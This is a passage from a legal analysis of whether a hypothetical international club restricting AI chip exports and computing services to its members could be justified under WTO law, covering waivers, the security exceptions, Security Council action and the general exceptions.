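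The club would therefore have to choose a feature that verifies how a chip is used without letting members switch off outsiders' chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that treaty inspectors and national regulators need substantially different things from hardware. The technology may not be ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could resist a capable government, although weaker ones might take only months.

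### If the club sells chips only to its members

Suppose M sells advanced chips to the other 19 members but denies licences to everyone else by default, as in the draft treaty. Q's data-centre operator applies for a licence to import chips identical to those in B, and M refuses.

A panel would start by identifying the government measure. Q cannot sue the club, so it would challenge M's export-licensing law. The club's treaty would not protect M, because Q never agreed to it.

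The panel would then ask whether the law restricts exports under Article XI:1. M might answer that a presumption of denial is not a ban, since officials consider each application. This argument would probably fail, because the 1988 semiconductor panel found that Japan had restricted exports merely by taking up to three months to issue licences for chips going to countries other than the United States, and M would usually refuse licences altogether.

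The panel would next consider discrimination. M sells freely to 19 members and refuses Q and 145 other WTO members, so it breaches Article XIII:1. It also breaches Article I:1, because it gives chips destined for B an advantage that it denies to like products destined for Q. The chips are alike because they come off the same production line. M could argue that B regulates AI properly and Q does not, but under the Belgian ruling such policy differences are irrelevant at this stage. The panel would then consider M's defences.

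Q therefore has the same three claims against M that N has against the EU. It would have them even if its AI laws were stricter than B's, because the rule depends on membership. If the club instead certified any country with adequate laws, as Trager and colleagues propose, Q could qualify more easily. But M would still restrict exports to uncertified countries, and a company in one of them could not gain access through its own conduct.

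An import ban would also revive the dispute over production methods that worried American officials in 2002. Suppose a furniture maker in Q designs a chair with AI from an uncertified country. Under a broad version of the plan by Trager and colleagues, M might refuse the chair even though it looks and works like any other. Trager and colleagues suggest that such restrictions would be legitimate technical barriers under the TBT Agreement. That is plausible for a required chip feature but much less so for a certificate about a government's laws, because the certificate does not concern the chair itself.

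Taiwan would complicate a members-only rule, as it does for diamonds. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues expect it to follow their treaty through separate arrangements instead of signing. Members would presumably still have to let it buy chipmaking equipment. Q could then ask why Taiwan may trade with the club when another non-party with good controls may not.

### If the club rents computing power only to members

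Q's software company sends its data to a data centre in M and pays for the processing. No goods cross the border, so GATT does not cover the processing itself. It falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services supplied across borders, to foreign customers in the supplier's country, through a foreign branch or by visiting staff.

GATS Article II requires a member to treat the "services and service suppliers" of every other member no less favourably than those of any other country, whether or not it has promised to open the sector. Article XVI, on market access, forbids measures such as caps on the number of suppliers or the volume of services, but only in sectors that a member lists in its schedule of commitments, and subject to any limits recorded there. Q would therefore have to check M's schedule before making a claim under Article XVI.

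Schedules from the 1990s do not mention AI computing, but many list data processing. Governments commonly based their schedules on a UN classification that includes the rental of computer time under that heading. A panel would probably accept that data processing covers modern cloud services. Trager and colleagues cite a 2009 ruling in which the Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings to include distribution over the internet.

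The club's rule is easiest to challenge if it also blocks foreign computing services. Suppose M forbids its companies to rent from data centres in Q but lets them rent from data centres in B. This breaches Article II of the GATS because M treats Q's suppliers worse than like suppliers from B. If M has promised full market access for data processing from abroad, the ban probably also breaches Article XVI, because in *US–Gambling* the Appellate Body treated a total ban on remote betting as a quota of zero.

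Q has a weaker case when M stops its own cloud companies from serving customers in Q. GATS has no equivalent of GATT Article XI's general ban on export restrictions. Its equal-treatment rule protects foreign services and their suppliers, but a company that rents computing power to train a model for its own use is only a customer. M's market-access commitments do not help that company either, because they concern foreign suppliers' access to M's market.

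But Q's software company may be a supplier too. If it sells a translation service to customers in M and runs it on computing power rented there, M's refusal makes it harder to compete with a company from B that can still rent. GATS covers measures affecting the supply of services, including a supplier's purchase and use of other services, so Q could argue that M treats its company worse than B's. M might reply that the rule restricts an input, not the translation service. Article XVI gives that reply some support, because a footnote excludes limits on inputs from the article's ban on caps on output, but Article II has no such footnote.

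GATT would apply again if a club enforced its rental rule through chip licences. The American rule of November 2026 works this way, because it controls the export of the chip and not the rental contract. If BIS refused to license chips for a data centre in Malaysia because the centre served Chinese companies, Malaysia could complain under Article XI:1 that the United States was restricting exports to its territory.

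China would find a GATT complaint harder, since the chips were never going to China and GATT's export rules prohibit discrimination between destinations, not between owners or customers of different nationalities. It would have to rely on GATS and show that the Chinese companies were themselves supplying services. The Appellate Body accepted in *EC–Bananas III* that one measure can fall under both agreements, so a club that wanted to limit its legal exposure would do better to regulate the rental directly, even though chip licences are easier to enforce.

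### How chips differ from diamonds

A chip club could work with far fewer governments than the diamond ban, which needed dozens because a smuggler could sell rough stones in any trading centre that stayed outside. According to CSIS (2025), a Washington research institute, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control key stages of chip production outside the United States. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

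Concentration also limits Q's choice of opponents. N can look for a diamond participant that the waiver does not cover, but Q gains nothing by suing a club member that makes no chips. It has to challenge M, whose law stops the sale. If Q won and M refused to comply, Q could retaliate only by restricting its own trade with M. A tariff on M's other exports might put pressure on M's government, but it would not get Q any chips.

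Concentrated supply is no defence under Article XI:1, and the likely members of a chip club have argued this themselves. China produced most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, when the United States, the EU and Japan complained about its export quotas on them in 2012. The complainants won in 2014. If they later kept chips from outsiders, Q could cite their arguments against them, although China had defended its quotas as conservation and a chip club would probably plead security.

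M's ban restricts exports, like the refusal to sell rough stones to N's cutting workshop, which is the hardest part of the diamond ban to defend. M cannot argue that its own consumers object to using the chips, because they use the same ones, so it has to base its case on what someone in Q might do with them.

But M can point to a more direct danger than the EU can, because an AI chip can itself process surveillance images or help design a weapon. Svetlicinii and Su observe in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* that governments increasingly regard a rival's purchases of dual-use goods and technologies as a threat to their security. The same chip can also read hospital scans, so M's officials cannot tell from an order alone what Q's data centre will do with it.

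## What legal cover such a club could use

When M refuses to sell chips to Q, it breaches GATT unless an exception applies or WTO members have waived the rules. If the club bans only chips without a verification feature, M has to defend its refusal to export those chips, but not discrimination between countries. If M sells chips only to the other 19 members, it has to defend both. If it rents computing power only to members, it needs less legal cover, because the WTO's rules on services barely limit export restrictions.

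Völkerrechtsblog notes that no panel has applied GATT to AI chips. Any answer about M is therefore an inference from the treaties and from rulings on other goods, except where a named scholar has argued the point.

### What a chip waiver would have to say

The diamond waiver, WT/L/518, is an obvious model, but most of its terms would need changing.

| Element | Diamond waiver of 2003 | Chip waiver |
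|---|---|---|
| Reason | Wars that diamonds had financed, as UN resolutions recorded | A danger that lies mostly in the future |
| Product | Rough diamonds | Chips above a performance threshold that needs regular revision |
| Obligations suspended | GATT Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1 | The same three, plus duties under the TBT Agreement and GATS |
| Measures covered | Those necessary to prohibit trade with non-participants | Bans, licences, quotas and conditions on use |
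| Rules the measures must follow | The Kimberley Process document, already adopted | A club treaty that governments have yet to negotiate |
| Who is covered | Listed members, and any other that implements the scheme and notifies | Could be the same |
| Duration | Four years, then extensions | A fixed term, with annual reviews |

Rough diamonds are easy to define, and the definition never has to change. Chips improve so quickly that a threshold set this year could cover ordinary equipment within a few years. WTO members could let the club update the threshold, but they would give up rights over goods that nobody could identify in advance.

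A chip waiver would also have to list more kinds of measure than the diamond waiver, which permits only prohibitions. The diamond waiver's wording would not have covered the quotas that the American tiered rule of 2025 gave most countries, nor would it cover a chip that stops working unless the club keeps sending approvals. Panels read waivers narrowly, so M could rely on a chip waiver only for the kinds of measure listed in its text.

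For rented computing power, the waiver would have to suspend parts of GATS. Article IX:3 of the WTO Agreement allows this, but the request would go first to the Council for Trade in Services, whereas the request about chips went to the goods council. Members waived GATS rules in 2011 to let one another favour service suppliers from the least developed countries. That waiver runs until the end of 2030, according to the agenda reproduced in *WTO: Little progress at year-end GC meeting* (Kanth, 2025). However, it was meant to help poor countries, and a computing waiver would exclude many of them.

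The waiver would have to name GATS Article II, on equal treatment, and probably Article XVI, on market access. *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services* (Adlung, 2014) confirms that a member may treat foreign customers differently according to their nationality and may restrict exports by its own companies. Foreign-owned companies established in a member's territory have more protection. In disputes over Mexican telecommunications and Chinese card payments, panels held that a promise to let foreign companies set up and supply a service also covers what they sell abroad. The panel in the Chinese case used data processing as an example.

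Suppose a company from Q owns a data centre in M and rents computing power to customers in Q. If M has promised full market access to foreign-owned data-processing companies, Q could argue that M may not stop these sales. M might answer that it has closed only one market and has not limited the company's total output. Adlung doubts this would work, because the panel in *US–Gambling* seemed to treat any upper limit as covered, even one on a single part of the market. M is also unlikely to have reserved a right to restrict such exports, since Adlung found no member that had.

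M could avoid the problem by restricting only its own cloud companies, but foreign-owned data centres in M could still serve Q freely. It is also unclear how far services rules from the early 1990s apply to AI, as Soprana concludes in a thesis. That is another reason for a waiver to name each GATS provision.

Even a well-drafted waiver would leave M open to a non-violation complaint. Many governments promised in the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 to abolish tariffs on semiconductors. If M was one of them, Q could argue that the club's import ban had taken away sales that Q's chipmaker could reasonably expect. The argument would not help Q's data-centre operator, because M promised to let chips in duty-free but made no commitment to export them.

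### Whether WTO members would agree to it

WTO members could reach consensus on the diamond waiver because few governments outside the scheme had much to lose, and no large country saw the scheme as an attempt to hold it back.

Almost every government wants computing power, and any of the 146 WTO members outside the 20-member club could block consensus by objecting. If the club left out China, China would almost certainly object, since it has already complained about the American controls. If China joined, as Scher and colleagues propose, a large country outside the club, such as India or Brazil, could still object.

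India has shown that it will use this power. Kanth reports that at the December 2025 General Council meeting, it rejected another extension of the members' agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The annual review of the diamond waiver was item 32 on the same agenda, and members spent almost seven hours on item 2 alone. Members would be very unlikely to leave a chip waiver so far down the agenda, so the club would have to defend it every year.

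If consensus failed, the club could ask for a vote. It has 20 of the 125 votes it would need, so 105 of the 146 members outside it would have to vote to give up their right to complain. The club would have to offer them something in return, such as cheap access to monitored data centres or help in meeting its standards. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries is a precedent for this kind of bargain, though parties created it to bring countries into the treaty, not to win WTO votes.

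Some of the club's members might dislike a vote on a waiver, even one they could win, because reviving such votes could leave them outvoted on the next waiver. A waiver is therefore unlikely for a club that excludes a large economy.

### Whether AI chips count as military supplies

M could instead rely on existing exceptions, which need nobody's consent. Article XXI(b)(ii) of GATT covers trade in arms, and trade in other goods to supply "a military establishment". It applies in peacetime, so M would not have to show an emergency.

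Jaffe thinks this is the best defence for the American controls on China. He expects the United States to establish an essential security interest easily, because no government has yet lost on that point and American officials said they wanted to impede China's military modernisation. He also cites the panel on Hong Kong labels, which observed that (b)(ii) concerns a type of trade and does not depend on how grave the situation is. News reports that the Chinese army had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls would help show the military connection.

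Svetlicinii and Su read the provision more strictly. They argue that a government must satisfy a "purpose test" by showing that the goods it restricts are meant to supply an army, directly or indirectly, not just that an army could use them. It must also have had information pointing to military supply when it imposed the restriction, for example from checks on the buyer.

The text supports the stricter reading because it refers to the purpose of the trade, not the possible uses of the goods. The history also supports it. When Australia proposed a broader exception for long-term defence plans, an American delegate objected that a government could restrict almost anything on that ground. In 1949 Czechoslovakia made a similar argument against American export controls, warning that practically everything could contribute to a country's "war potential". Czechoslovakia lost the vote, but GATT's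 members did not explain why, so its defeat is weak evidence against its reading.

The United States might satisfy even the stricter test for some Chinese buyers. China's policy of civil–military fusion encourages private companies to supply the army directly, as Svetlicinii and Su describe, so selling a chip to a civilian company could indirectly supply the army. But Washington would still need some evidence of this for the buyers it refuses, which case-by-case licensing can produce. A blanket ban is harder to defend. A bill that a committee of the House of Representatives approved in January 2026 contains one, a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China.

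Q's position is quite different from China's. Q's data-centre operator serves hospitals and shops, and Q has no quarrel with M. Jaffe describes a test with three factors, proposed by the trade lawyer Kentaro Ikeda: how likely the goods are to reach an army, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether the country restricting them faces military tension. Only the goods' military sensitivity clearly favours M. If M had evidence that the operator was buying for an army, M could refuse that order, but (b)(ii) would not cover a presumption of denial against 146 WTO members.

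The provision also fits poorly with the reasons for such a club. Many supporters want to prevent accidents by civilian developers, but a civilian company training a dangerous model is not supplying an army. Svetlicinii and Su conclude that (b)(ii) does not cover human rights concerns, and the same reasoning would exclude accidents.

### Whether the risk from AI is an emergency

M's other security argument would be that AI has created an "emergency in international relations" under Article XXI(b)(iii). Panels have looked for war, the threat of war, or a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between countries. Kim (2025) reads the rulings as requiring war or a complete severance of relations, and concludes that even American subsidies for chip factories would fall outside the exception. This reading is slightly stricter than the panels' wording, but M would struggle to meet either test.

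The text requires an emergency in international relations. Excess steel capacity failed this test in 2022, and M could point out that AI, unlike excess steel capacity, threatens lives. But a technology can be extremely dangerous without any breakdown in relations between governments, and M and Q may be on excellent terms.

Timing is also a problem, because a government must act "in time of" the emergency, while a club meant to prevent disasters has to act before they happen. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, criticise panels for focusing more on when a government may act than on what it does. Under the panels' approach, M could lose for acting too early, even if its controls were modest and sensible.

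A panel could well find an emergency, however, if one government used AI in a serious attack on another, or if governments threatened force over a rival's data centres. M would then need only a plausible link between the emergency and its refusal to sell to Q, such as evidence that chips were reaching the attacker through countries like Q.

### The security exception for computing services

GATS has its own security exception, Article XIV *bis*, with largely the same wording as GATT's. A government that invokes either must prove that it applies, according to a paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The United States has invoked both against China's complaint.

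The GATS version covers services supplied, directly or indirectly, "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". It has no separate category for arms, so M could not argue that computing power is an implement of war. It also requires governments to inform the Council for Trade in Services of such measures as fully as possible.

The purpose test should be easier to satisfy for rented computing power than for chips. Once M's chipmaker has shipped a chip, M has little control over who uses it. But a cloud company in M knows who is paying, can ask what the work is for, and can end the contract. M could therefore block service to a defence contractor in Q and still allow it for a hospital there. For the same reason, a panel would be less likely to accept a ban on every customer in Q.

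The emergency argument is no stronger under GATS. If WTO members adopted the American proposal to let each government judge its own security claims, M would win under both agreements. China would also win if it withheld the minerals that M's chipmakers need.

### A binding Security Council decision

The UN Security Council could give the club the most complete legal cover. If it ordered all UN members to withhold advanced chips from countries without approved safeguards, M could rely on Article XXI(c) of GATT, and on the matching paragraph of GATS if the order included computing services. M would not have to show that the chips were supplying a military or that there was an emergency, and Q would also have to carry out the order.

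The Council has imposed worldwide export controls before. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. M might argue that the resolution already covers AI chips, because it refers to equipment on national control lists that could help to design such weapons. That would be a very broad reading. The resolution requires "appropriate" controls, and M would struggle to show that these include refusing Q chips for a hospital's scans because Q has not joined a club.

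A new decision needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An abstention does not count as a veto. If the club shut out China or Russia, the excluded country could veto the decision. Völkerrechtsblog reports that Russia has already blocked new controls on advanced semiconductors in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls by consensus. The United States and some allies have coordinated their controls outside the group.

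Even if the United States and China led the club together, Russia would have to agree or abstain for the Security Council to act. The Council might approve an embargo on one country whose AI programme alarmed all five permanent members, but it is much less likely to approve a permanent ban on everyone outside the club.

### Preventing AI accidents under the general exceptions

If M wants to prevent accidents, the exception for human life in GATT Article XX(b) fits its aim better than the security exceptions. If a developer in Q trained a system that helped someone make a deadly virus, people in M could die too, so M would be protecting its own population. This defence is weaker for the diamond ban, which protects people abroad, because the exception may not cover them.

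M would have to prove a danger that experts disagree about. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body held that a government may rely on respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree, and may choose its own level of protection. This ruling would help M, but the evidence on asbestos was much firmer than any forecast about AI.

M must also show that its refusal to sell reduces the danger. In 2011 a panel rejected China's argument that its export limits on coke and other raw materials protected health by reducing pollution, because China had not shown that the limits contributed materially to that goal. M would have a strong case for refusing an order large enough to train a leading model, but a weak one for refusing a few chips used to read hospital scans. A ban on sales above some quantity would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on all sales of advanced chips.

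Q would then propose less restrictive alternatives, two of which are in the club's own designs. M could sell chips with a verification feature to Q, or rent Q monitored computing power in member countries, which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows by default. If the feature is reliable enough for chips in B, Q can ask why it is not reliable enough for the same chips in Q. M's best answer is that inspectors can visit data centres in B, but that answer fails if Q offers to admit inspectors too.

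Public morals would be a weaker defence. M would have to show that its people think it wrong to sell chips to countries with poor AI rules, and the 2026 panel on American tax credits examined closely whether a law was really designed to protect morals. For rented computing power, GATS Article XIV(a) is a better option because it also covers public order if there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The threat of a catastrophic accident would qualify if M could show that it was real.

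### Whether an equivalence test would satisfy the chapeau

A members-only ban would probably fail under the chapeau if Q's safeguards matched B's. The best precedent is *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres breed mosquitoes and cause toxic fires. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect health. But Brazil had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against it. The ban failed under the chapeau because the exemption had nothing to do with health.

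M would have the same difficulty if it sold chips to B because B was a member and not because B was safe. The second *US–Shrimp* ruling suggests that letting non-members prove their safeguards are equivalent would remove much of the problem. But M would have to hold members to the same standard. If B kept its chips after failing an inspection, Q could cite that as proof that M was judging buyers by membership.

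In the first shrimp ruling, the Appellate Body criticised American officials for giving countries no formal hearing, no written reasons and no way to appeal. The club would need to provide all three, preferably through inspectors who do not work for M's chip industry. It could still refuse a country that failed the test or would not admit inspectors. The relevant conditions in Q and B would then differ, and M would have a good chance of winning if it had also proved that its measure was necessary.

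### A treaty among the members

The club could write its rules into a treaty, which no outsider could block. The treaty would give B a reason not to complain if M delayed a shipment for inspection. It would not take away Q's rights, and after the 2015 ruling on Peru's farm duties, a panel might not apply the treaty even between club members where it conflicted with WTO rules.

The members could not rely on GATT's exception for free-trade areas either. Article XXIV requires them to free substantially all the trade between them, and GATS Article V requires substantial coverage of services sectors. An agreement limited to chips and computing power meets neither condition.

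The treaty would be more useful if it included a clause like the Montreal Protocol's, which allows trade with an outsider that complies. Such a clause is not a defence alone, but it would give M the equivalence test it needs under the chapeau. If the chip club had to decide by consensus whether an outsider complied, a rival of Q could keep Q out for reasons unrelated to safety. An expert panel with a deadline and a duty to explain its findings would be easier to defend.

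### What happens if the club acts without cover

If M adopts a members-only ban and Q complains, a panel would probably rule against M unless M had evidence about particular buyers. If M is the United States, it could then stop the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Japan, the EU and China all belong to the interim appeal arrangement, so a Chinese complaint against Japan or the EU could end in a binding ruling.

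Svetlicinii and Su report a warning within the EU that China could bring a WTO challenge against the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines. A chip club could hardly do without equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, so the member best placed to ignore a ruling would be asking more exposed partners to take the legal risk.

If Q won a binding ruling and M did not comply, Q could ask for permission to retaliate. Blocking M's goods might hurt Q more than M, but WTO rules sometimes allow a complainant to suspend intellectual-property rights instead. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua, which had won the dispute over online betting, suspend American rights worth up to $21 million a year. For a country shut out of the chip trade, threatening to ignore M's patents or software copyrights could be more useful than threatening a tariff.

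An appeal that nobody can hear prevents the WTO from authorising retaliation, but some governments have passed laws that let them retaliate without waiting for authorisation. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate after winning before a panel if the other side blocks the case by appealing. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Under the rule that the US Commerce Department's BIS issued in November 2026, chips going to Brazil need a licence unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company. Brazil could challenge that rule, win before a panel and then restrict American trade under its own law. The United States could answer that this retaliation breaches WTO rules.

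China has retaliated without a WTO ruling. After the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and armies use, to the United States. Jaffe reports that China later eased some of its mineral controls and that the United States paused a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted companies. The two governments reached that bargain outside the WTO, based on what each could withhold from the other.

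### Whether cover still matters

A sceptic could argue that the club should not seek legal cover. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 without a waiver, and China's complaint has still not reached a panel. Governments not covered by the diamond waiver have faced no complaints either. Asking for a waiver would suggest that M's ban was unlawful and give China the chance to veto the waiver. Concentrated supply would protect M better than any WTO decision, because a country that wants chips has little to gain from filing a complaint. Fowler (2025), in *The Battle for Semiconductor Supremacy*, writes of a "Security Exception era" at the WTO, and a carefully drafted waiver may seem unnecessary in such an era.

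This argument is persuasive for the United States acting alone, but a club needs other governments to join and stay. In 2002 the United States, Canada and Japan all worried about the diamond ban's legality, and Canada thought a waiver necessary even though a complaint was unlikely. Smaller members of a chip club would have more reason to worry, since China could restrict mineral exports to them and also win a binding ruling against some of them. Legal cover would make Chinese retaliation harder to justify to other governments, though it would not prevent it.

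Legal cover can also matter under a country's own law. The American diamond ban depends on the WTO waiver because Congress made the waiver a condition in the statute. If a club member's parliament did the same for chips, its ban could not start without legal cover and might end when that cover expired. Parliaments need not add such a condition, but some may insist on it before letting officials block a profitable trade.

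Finally, M may want to use WTO rules itself. If it ignores them when it sells chips, it will find it harder to complain when another country withholds rare earths. These reasons justify designing the club to need as little legal cover as possible, though they would not justify abandoning a club that prevented a catastrophe.

### Which routes the club could combine

M can plead several exceptions in the same case and needs only one to succeed for each measure. It would do best to divide its controls by purpose. It could refuse buyers it has reason to link to an army and defend those refusals under the security exceptions. For other buyers, it could require certified chips and inspections and defend these rules as protection of human life. A single law that mixed military rivalry, accidents and industrial leadership would invite the objection that defeated the American tax credits, namely that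 the measure was not designed for the aim the government later pleaded.

The treaty and its clause for compliant outsiders would support the defence based on human life. The Security Council could add a decision for a particular country if its permanent members agreed. None of these steps requires M to give up the others.

M could also seek a waiver while still arguing that it does not need one, just as the diamond waiver's preamble leaves open whether the ban was lawful. But if M requested a waiver first and one country vetoed it, M would have made its legal doubts public and gained nothing. It would be safer to admit compliant outsiders first, then ask for a waiver covering only sales to countries that refuse inspection. Q could accept that waiver without losing its chips, though a country that refused inspection could still block it.
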